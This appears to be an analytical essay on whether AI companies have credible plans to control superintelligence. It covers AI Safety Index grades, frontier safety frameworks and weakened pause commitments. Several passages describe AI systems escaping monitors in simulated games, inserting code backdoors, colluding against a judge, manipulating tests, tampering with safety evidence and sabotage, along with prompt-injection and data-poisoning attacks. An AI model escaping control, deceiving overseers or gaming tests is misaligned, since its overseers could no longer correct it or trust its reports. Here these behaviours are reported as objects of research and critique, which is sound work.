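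| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Monitors improved, the escaping AI stayed level | 9.4% |

The 400 points in the table are the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The percentages are the estimated chances that a whole chain of supervision succeeds, using the number of steps that gives the best result. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time give a 73% chance overall. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, which helps most in games where Guards gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do. In games where a Houdini beats a Guard of equal ability, a single step appears to work best. Success generally fell further as the gap grew beyond 400 points.

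Even the debate result is poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a company shouldn't assume a chain of AI supervisors will work.

But the percentages depend heavily on the games. In Wargames, more capable models were no better at escaping, but more capable monitors were better at stopping them. The estimate is still only 9.4%, so the Guards must have started at a large disadvantage. Some of that disadvantage may come from the narrator, a third model that decided what happened in each simulated month and whether the AI had escaped at the end. In 12% of the transcripts, it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate. Stricter rules did not change the results much, but the researchers acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

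The trend in Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it looks, because more capable models won more often only because their altered programs were more likely to work. The backdoors in the working programs were no harder to find. The researchers measured only single steps and calculated the results for chains. The steps in a real chain might not be independent, because a supervisor that missed a fault might pass it on to its successor. The researchers also told the models to deceive rather than training them to.

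These limitations could make the estimates too pessimistic or too optimistic. A company can use several monitors at once, restrict what a model can do and have people check its work, none of which the games represent well. But a superintelligence might find methods of escape that no current model would think of, and the two debaters might collude against the judge. The study supports its 9.4% estimate of success less strongly than it supports the conclusion that a company relying on AI supervisors should measure how both the supervisors and the systems they oversee improve.

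### Tegmark's demand for a calculated risk

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic tests could eventually yield an estimate of the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the Trinity test of July 1945 because he and his colleagues had calculated that the chance of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere was less than three in 100,000. Tegmark has called on AI companies to calculate their own probability of losing control before they build superintelligence, but the nine companies in his institute's 2026 index had not published even an upper limit.

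The case for doing the calculation is that current estimates are mostly opinions, and experts disagree widely. The paper contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the probability negligible, with Dario Amodei, who has put it at 10% to 20%. A published calculation would let other researchers see and test the assumptions behind the number.

It would also show how risk accumulates. Suppose a company runs the same risk, p, of losing control each time it supervises a dangerous new system, and does so at intervals of τ. The chance that it is still in control falls to half after τ × log(½) / log(1 − p). With a 10% risk once a year, that takes about six and a half years. At Russell's one in a hundred million, it takes about 69 million years. Companies could therefore reduce the danger by taking the risk less often as well as by making each occasion safer.

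The objection to Russell's standard applies here too. Compton could use known physics, but AI developers have no tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so their estimate would depend on guesses. A company could also choose favourable assumptions and present the result as more precise than it is. Even NRC staff, with far better data, generally used their safety goals without stating numerically how confident they were. The companies could reasonably publish a wide range, with their reasons and the test results that would change it, which would be more useful than a single percentage.

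Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, quotes Tegmark also calling for "an FDA for AI". Like the US agency that approves medicines, it would require companies to convince experts that their products were safe before selling them. This would not require a calculated probability, but a check before sale could come too late, since companies often use their most capable models internally first.

### Missing plans and unworkable ones

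In Future of Life Institute's *AI experts major AI companies have significant safety gaps*, David Krueger of the Université de Montréal said that companies whose leaders predict that AI could end humanity "have no strategy to avert such a fate." Russell said that none of the companies' safety work provided a quantitative guarantee, and that providing one did not seem possible with the current approach to AI.

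Krueger asks for a strategy, whereas Russell wants researchers to design a different technology that is safe by construction. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he compares making existing AI safe to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build superintelligence, so a more detailed plan for building it would not satisfy them either.

The claim that no plan could work needs far more evidence than the claim that none exists. Critics would have to show that present methods cannot align or contain a superintelligence, and neither the book nor the oversight games show this. The companies haven't shown that present methods can do so either, and Russell's argument puts the burden of proof on them.

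The two claims also imply different criticisms of the companies. If a workable plan is possible, a company is at fault for not having one, and rules requiring it to publish its strategy could help. If no plan could work, the company's mistake would be continuing to build rather than failing to write a plan, and disclosure rules would help only if they led the company to stop or a government to stop it.

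## How an independent panel graded the companies

The narrowest form of the charge is that no company has published a plan, and researchers can test it by reading what the companies have published. The Future of Life Institute has done this four times for its AI Safety Index, each time asking outside experts to grade what its staff found. The July 2026 edition was the newest on the Institute's home page at the start of December.

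### From documents to grades

The Institute chose nine companies, starting from the April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people vote on models. It looked for developers that were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition.

The researchers then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They stopped collecting on 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. The Institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

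Seven reviewers, all from universities or non-profits, volunteered to grade the evidence, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade per domain and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The Institute assigned domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded all six. It then converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus moves the grade by 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall score.

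Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Its letters, in the order of the domains above, were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Anyone who averages those letters gets a slightly lower number:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The difference comes from rounding. The Future of Life Institute rounds each domain average down to a letter grade but calculates the overall score from the unrounded averages. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lists both the average and the letter for each domain. Anthropic's average of 1.57 for existential safety became a D+, although it was closer to a C-.

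Anthropic's grades in the five domains other than existential safety average 2.8, a B-, so existential safety lowers its overall grade only slightly. If the reviewers had given it zero in that domain instead of a D+, which stands for an average between 1.3 and just under 1.7, its overall score would have been about 2.4, still a C+. The overall grade is therefore poor evidence of whether a company has a plan for controlling superintelligence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

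### What the existential-safety grade covers

The existential-safety domain is the one that bears on the charge. It has four indicators:

- Strategy: whether the company has published a credible and detailed strategy for catastrophic risks from AGI and superintelligence.
- Internal monitoring and control: whether it has systems, or concrete plans for systems, that would catch a misaligned model in use inside the company. General statements don't count, and neither does research on monitoring that the company hasn't said it will use.
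- Technical safety research: what it has published that could help to avert large-scale harm.
- Support for outside research: whether it offers other safety researchers mentoring, money or unusually deep access to its models.

Of the four indicators, only the one on strategy directly measures whether a company has a plan. The reviewers gave a single grade based on all four, so a company with no strategy could still earn credit for its research.

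According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outsiders. On the reviewers' scale, an F means "no credible strategy", while a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. A reviewer grading the three companies on strategy alone could have argued for an F.

### What the researchers found at each company

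The researchers found neither an explicit strategy for controlling AGI nor numerical limits on the risk of failure at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The three companies differ more in the safety measures they take without such a strategy.

Anthropic had published 46 pieces of safety research since the start of 2023, the most of any company. For models that can automate important areas of research, it has promised to keep logs of all critical AI development and to have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. But some stricter controls, such as enforcing usage rules on every employee, including the chief executive, appear in its policy only as recommendations for the whole industry.

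OpenAI had published 28 pieces of research and was more specific about monitoring. A strong reasoning model reviews the actions, reasoning and tool use of the company's internal coding agents, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or break security rules. OpenAI says this monitoring covers all its standard internal coding agents.

Google DeepMind had published 40 pieces, more than OpenAI, but received a lower grade. The Institute does not explain why, though the monitoring indicator may be part of the reason. DeepMind commits to extra safeguards on internal use only if it first judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Its detailed technical report of April 2025 came from the safety team, so it may not amount to a company strategy. In 2024, reviewers had already warned that posts by DeepMind's alignment researchers could not be taken as the plans of the whole organisation.

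The other six companies each received an F. Meta had published nine pieces of research, added loss of control to its safety framework, and promised reports on the risks of using its models internally. The researchers said it had started to engage with the subject but had no strategy. They found that xAI had made some early efforts but no progress since. When the Institute asked in the 2024 survey for a public document explaining xAI's plan for existential safety, xAI linked to a page about its Grok chatbot.

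The researchers found neither a public strategy nor a public plan for internal monitoring from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. They counted four pieces of published safety research from Alibaba Cloud and none from DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Z.ai told the Institute that it had an unpublished strategy, and that it logged all internal use of its models, kept the logs for at least 30 days and checked them for abnormal behaviour.

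### Four editions, little movement

The first Index came out in December 2024, and new editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The table gives the existential-safety grades from three of the four editions. A dash means that the edition did not cover the company. The December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
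|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

The best grade in July 2026 was the same as 19 months earlier, although AI systems had become far more capable. The 2026 report's executive summary says that no company "exceeds C-" in this domain, which is true but makes the grades sound slightly better than they were, since no company reached a C-.

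OpenAI's rise from D- to D+ is the only clear improvement, and it may not reflect a better plan. In 2024 the Institute picked a subset of its reviewers to grade this domain, and only four of that year's seven panelists remained in 2026. The indicators also changed. The first edition looked at companies' goals for building AGI and had no separate indicator for monitoring models in internal use, where OpenAI can now point to something specific.

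The written findings are easier to compare than the letter grades. In 2024 reviewers said that no company had put forward an official strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. They thought Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" described its approach in fair detail but was unlikely to prevent the main risks, and that OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" set out reasonable principles but was not a plan. The Institute again found no explicit plans at any of the companies in December 2025 and July 2026. Several of the same people judged each time, so the three findings are not independent. They do show that nothing the companies published in that period changed the panel's mind.

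### How far to trust the grades

Small differences between grades mean very little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, and the Institute marked the change with a downward arrow, but the score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer could have raised OpenAI's overall score by 1/42, or about 0.02, by grading it a full letter higher in a single domain. That is roughly what it needed to regain the C+. OpenAI's grade also appears as a C+ in one place in the report's text but as a C in the table.

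Readers also can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential and reports no measure of agreement, such as the range of grades in each domain. A D+ could mean that every reviewer thought a company was weak, or that some gave it a C and others an F. Near-unanimity would be much stronger evidence for the finding that no strategy exists than a split panel would.

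Some of the published comments suggest that reviewers applied different standards. One reviewer argued that studying a model's internal workings was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention." Another objected to relying mainly on alignment, on the grounds that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably came from models that were too willing to please or obey. A reviewer with that view might give a low grade to even a very detailed alignment plan. The grade therefore reflects both whether a company has a plan and whether reviewers think its approach is right.

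The evidence sheets are not entirely neutral either. In the box on Anthropic's strategy, the researchers wrote that the company had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race." This is an opinion about Anthropic's conduct, and reviewers read it just before they graded the company. Several of them later criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing towards AI that improves itself. They may well have thought so already, but the Institute could have avoided doubt about whether it had influenced them by leaving such remarks out.

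The publisher also campaigns. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models, which drew 30,000 signatures, according to TIME. It says one aim of the Index is "creating reputational pressure" on companies. When the July 2026 edition came out, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Krueger, one of the reviewers, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement the Institute published alongside the results.

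Two indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the Institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they can raise or lower a company's overall grade but shouldn't affect its grade for existential safety.

The Institute's views are more likely to have influenced the grades than to have influenced the finding about strategies. Whether a D+ is too harsh is a matter of judgement, and a panel less worried about superintelligence might have been more generous. But the Institute publishes its evidence with links to the sources, and a company could rebut the finding by producing a document the researchers had missed. The company would still have to persuade people that the document was a strategy and not a list of principles.

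### How the companies responded

In 2024 OpenAI declined to take part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the Institute to material they had already published. All four answered the survey in 2026. They had a reason to do so even if they disagreed with the grades, because not answering counts against a company. xAI, whereas it had answered in 2024 and 2025, did not answer in 2026, and its overall grade fell from D to F.

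Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework isn't suited to its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark replied that the Institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey and heard nothing back.

If Mistral's complaint is that the method penalises open models, it is partly right. One indicator in the current-harms domain is whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much easier when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. In December 2025 the Institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing its models' weights, the numbers needed to run and alter a model.

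The complaint is much weaker for existential safety. The researchers counted openness in Mistral's favour there, noting that its releases give outside researchers "de facto deep access." A company that releases open models can still publish a strategy and do safety research. It arguably has more need to explain beforehand how it will decide what is safe to release, because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

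### What an F measures

An F for existential safety can mean that a company has published nothing, done nothing, or both. The Institute gives an F to any average score below 0.7, so xAI (0.35), Meta (0.17) and Zhipu (0) all received an F in 2024.

Z.ai's F partly reflects what it hasn't published. If its survey answers are true, it has a strategy and monitors its models internally. The Institute published the company's short account of the monitoring, but the strategy remains unpublished. The Institute can still reasonably argue for an F, since outsiders can't rely on a plan they have never seen. But the grade doesn't show that Z.ai is less prepared than a company with a D.

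Secrecy is common enough in the industry that this may be true elsewhere too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, not how safe they are. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, although the researchers had also made several indicators harder to satisfy.

Meta answered the survey, publishes some safety research and has begun to include loss of control in its framework, so its F mostly reflects the lack of a strategy to connect these efforts. The researchers found no strategy or safety research from DeepSeek or Mistral, so it is more likely that these companies have not done the work. Neither answered the survey, where they could have said, as Z.ai did, that they had a strategy they were not ready to publish.

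## Why safety frameworks are said to fall short of a plan

Developers often answer the charge by pointing to their safety frameworks. For example, Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy after Jacob Coxon resigned. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B- for its framework and a D+ for existential safety, so in the panel's view a company can have a fairly good framework and still lack a credible plan for superintelligence.

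### From a threat to a decision

A safety framework connects a danger to a decision in five steps. The company describes how a model could help cause a catastrophe. It names the level of ability at which this becomes realistic, tests its models for that ability, and sets out the safeguards it needs once a model reaches that level. Someone then decides whether the company may train the model further, use it or release it.

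Weapons are the clearest case. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, and guard against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later rewrite of the policy, says it turned these protections on in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models were dangerous enough to need them.

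The main strength of a framework is that it lets a company protect people from a model before settling how dangerous the model is. The framework's steps are much harder to follow when the danger comes from the AI system itself.

### Automated AI research, step by step

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic is concerned about this capability in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it tests only for AI research. AI that improves AI could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

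Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much to research, or the speed the company would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

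Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, which is a bigger change than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these gains are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years in one would be worth:

(3 × 3)² = 81

Few companies define a threshold this precisely, but Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." It clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the second case would not apply if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For instance, if AI systems did most of the research but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain, Anthropic would not count that as a dramatic acceleration,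 because the two effects might continue to cancel out. The company would still have come to depend on AI systems whose research people might struggle to check.

The policy does not specify which tests will show that a model has reached the threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance. The difficulty of applying an earlier, lower threshold suggests why. Version 2.2 imposed extra requirements once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

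Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research. It does have a threshold, likely to apply earlier, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. At that threshold, Anthropic will report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

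The safeguards for automated research come in two lists. The first contains measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The company will keep the logs of AI development described earlier, fund ambitious security research, and examine its models' behaviour and internal workings. It also wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws.

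The second list is a much more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis, so the developer should consider whether they have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this list unilaterally.

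Neither list explains how to train a model to have safe goals. The recommendations describe what a developer would have to show and suggest some evidence, such as signs that models do not tend to deceive. If researchers cannot produce that evidence, the policy offers no other method of alignment.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They receive internal and sometimes external comments, which they can overrule. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

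Once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine Anthropic's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy and can publish criticism, but has no veto. This scrutiny may also come after staff have started using the model. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has reported on.

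Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Many people expect that process to lead to superintelligence. The policy has no higher threshold, so it sets no further checkpoints for the period that worries critics most.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

Anthropic's policy is one of the more detailed frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions and gave some criteria more weight than others within each.

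Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The last column below gives the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Every peer's best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
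| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, especially in governance, where at least one company already follows each good practice but few follow many of them. Risk analysis, which covers thresholds, limits on acceptable risk and the promise to halt, is harder to fix this way because even the best practices combined reach only 39%.

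Few thresholds include numbers. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception, as one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself would be met if models advanced by one generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

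No company said how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it would refuse to proceed. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give an acceptable probability of such harm, which is the number Stuart Russell asks for. Google DeepMind set no limit for the risk of misalignment, saying its thresholds for that risk were exploratory.

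Companies test mainly for dangers they have already listed. All 12 scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk. A model with an unexpected dangerous ability might pass every test because nobody had thought to test for it.

The weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%, was what Stelling and colleagues call assurance processes, meaning ways to show that a model will not escape control or turn against its developers. The best companies scored only 25% for their plans to develop such processes, so copying the industry's best practice would not supply the missing account of alignment. Companies typically described open research questions about assurance, whereas several gave detailed plans for preventing theft.

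Governance varied widely. Ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead, but far fewer had anyone well placed to challenge the decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who can also act without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the leaders' decisions, which earned the company one of the two highest scores for board oversight. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

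Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, and acknowledge that AI risk management is young compared with aviation safety. They scored documents, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one that wrote more. They also checked whether a framework contained a process, not how good the process was. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the 2026 rewrite, so the 34% doesn't describe the current version.

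These limitations affect the rankings more than the main finding, since anyone can check the frameworks for a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding the companies to account.

### Safeguards of uncertain strength

Even a framework that specified every safeguard would depend on the safeguards working. In a November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues judged that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between uses. Developers release new models so quickly that researchers have little time to test safeguards in realistic conditions.

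Some of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to bypass its safeguards. Developers reported that these attacks were succeeding less often, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Other researchers planted a hidden weakness in a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data.

Developers respond by layering safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. This helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues think layering can offer much stronger protection than any single measure, though they describe all current techniques as flawed. Their update is not fully independent of the SaferAI study, because Malcolm Murray worked on both.

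Most of this evidence is about people attacking or misusing models. A framework that performed well against such attacks would still need separate evidence that its safeguards could contain a model working against its developers.

### How the promises to pause have changed

If safeguards might not be ready in time, the promise to stop is the most important part of a framework. The table compares Anthropic's promise across three versions of its policy: Anthropic (2023), the May 2025 version and the July 2026 version. The 2025 entry on rivals comes from wording that Stelling and colleagues quote.

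| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behaviour counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause the development of more capable models, delay releases, or both | Other companies' dangerous models are no excuse |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally or more capable models until security is ready | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival had the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards |
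| 3.4, July 2026 | Delay is compulsory only in certain situations | Those situations depend on what rivals are doing |

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was fairly specific. The company would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and better methods, increased fourfold. It aimed to set its warning threshold early enough to leave a sixfold margin before the real danger level, so that training would not pass that level between tests. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

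The first version also anticipated the argument about competitors. Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It would substantially loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

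Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support it. By May 2025 the policy also gave the company more options to try before pausing and allowed it to lower its requirements in response to a rival, so the commitment already depended partly on competitors before the 2026 rewrite.

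That rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, called it the policy's most significant update yet. Under the policy as it stood in July, Anthropic must delay if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if all its leading rivals can make strong arguments that their models are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

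Neither rule covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and a clarification in April confirmed that it remains free to do so, but a company has that freedom without a policy. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

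Some readers felt that the company had changed the terms of its promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies making similar ones, the company could have stated this directly in the policy. The first version supports this reading.

Other developers moved in the same direction:

- Google DeepMind softened its promise to put work on hold to something its response "may involve", then dropped it.
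- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, called Critical, if safeguards were not ready. Stelling and colleagues note that its framework also lets it judge its safeguards partly against those of competitors.
- Meta changed the response to its highest risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Its earlier promise already had a limit, since it applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A second company with an equally dangerous model might therefore not have had to stop.

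Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index concluded that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. The texts support that description, although the companies' current commitments differ. Anthropic must still delay in some circumstances and has published a long explanation of why it changed its commitment. Stelling and colleagues complain that other companies have revised their frameworks without recording what changed and why, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell sensible updates from weakened commitments.

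### The case for if-then commitments

Frameworks consist of promises of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, has defended these if-then commitments as a way to act before people agree about the risks. Someone who thinks AI will never run its own research can make the same promise as someone who expects it next year. The sceptic gives up little if the ability never appears, and the company has time to prepare if it does.

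When Anthropic adopted the approach in 2023, it hoped the promise would force its own teams to finish safeguards before a launch, and that other companies might copy it. It also hoped evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. By the time the required safeguards became too hard for one company, it hoped governments would be ready to help.

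The first two hopes partly came true. Anthropic built better filters to block dangerous questions and answers because its policy required stronger protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea.

The hope of wider agreement mostly failed, because it turned out to be hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

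This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument. An if-then commitment lets people postpone their disagreement about the risk, but the same disagreement may return when they have to decide whether the "if" has happened. A company can avoid this by treating doubt as a reason to act, as Anthropic did in 2025, but it will find it much harder to persuade its rivals to accept the same burdens on ambiguous evidence.

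### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic also came to doubt that it could provide the safeguards required at higher levels. It cites a report on protecting AI models by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it said openly which safeguards it could promise alone and which would need the whole industry or governments.

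Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if it stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe than if it had continued. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

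The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, and the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made a similar point about competition.

But the argument assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than harm. A company that keeps developing frontier AI adds its own risk and may push its rivals to move faster. It also has a strong commercial reason to believe that the world needs it to continue. Every developer that considers itself more careful than the others could reason the same way, and then none of them would stop.

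Anthropic has tried to limit this problem. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, it must publish its reasoning and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These disclosures should make the decision easier to criticise, but critics would still have no way to stop it.

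### Whether frameworks were ever meant to be plans

Companies can fairly object that frameworks were not designed to do what critics ask of them. Anthropic describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety. In 2023 it compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and thought it too early to define safeguards for much more capable models with any confidence. When announcing the policy, Anthropic said these safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems.

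Anthropic did, however, include a way to extend the 2023 policy. It sorted models and their safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and promised to define each level before training models that belonged to the one below. It hoped that this approach could "scale to extremely powerful AI". The company would not need a complete plan at the start, because it would either have the next step ready or pause until it did.

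In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2 of its policy still required it to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold. But when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet described the level 4 safeguards in detail. In 2026 it stopped defining future levels by lists of safeguards and made the duty to delay depend on competitors.

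Each change had a plausible reason, but together they removed the 2023 policy's requirement that Anthropic wait until researchers had worked out how to make the next model safe. That requirement had made an unfinished plan acceptable. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic might go ahead without a solution and publish a report explaining why.

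## Companies pursuing superintelligence with no published safety approach

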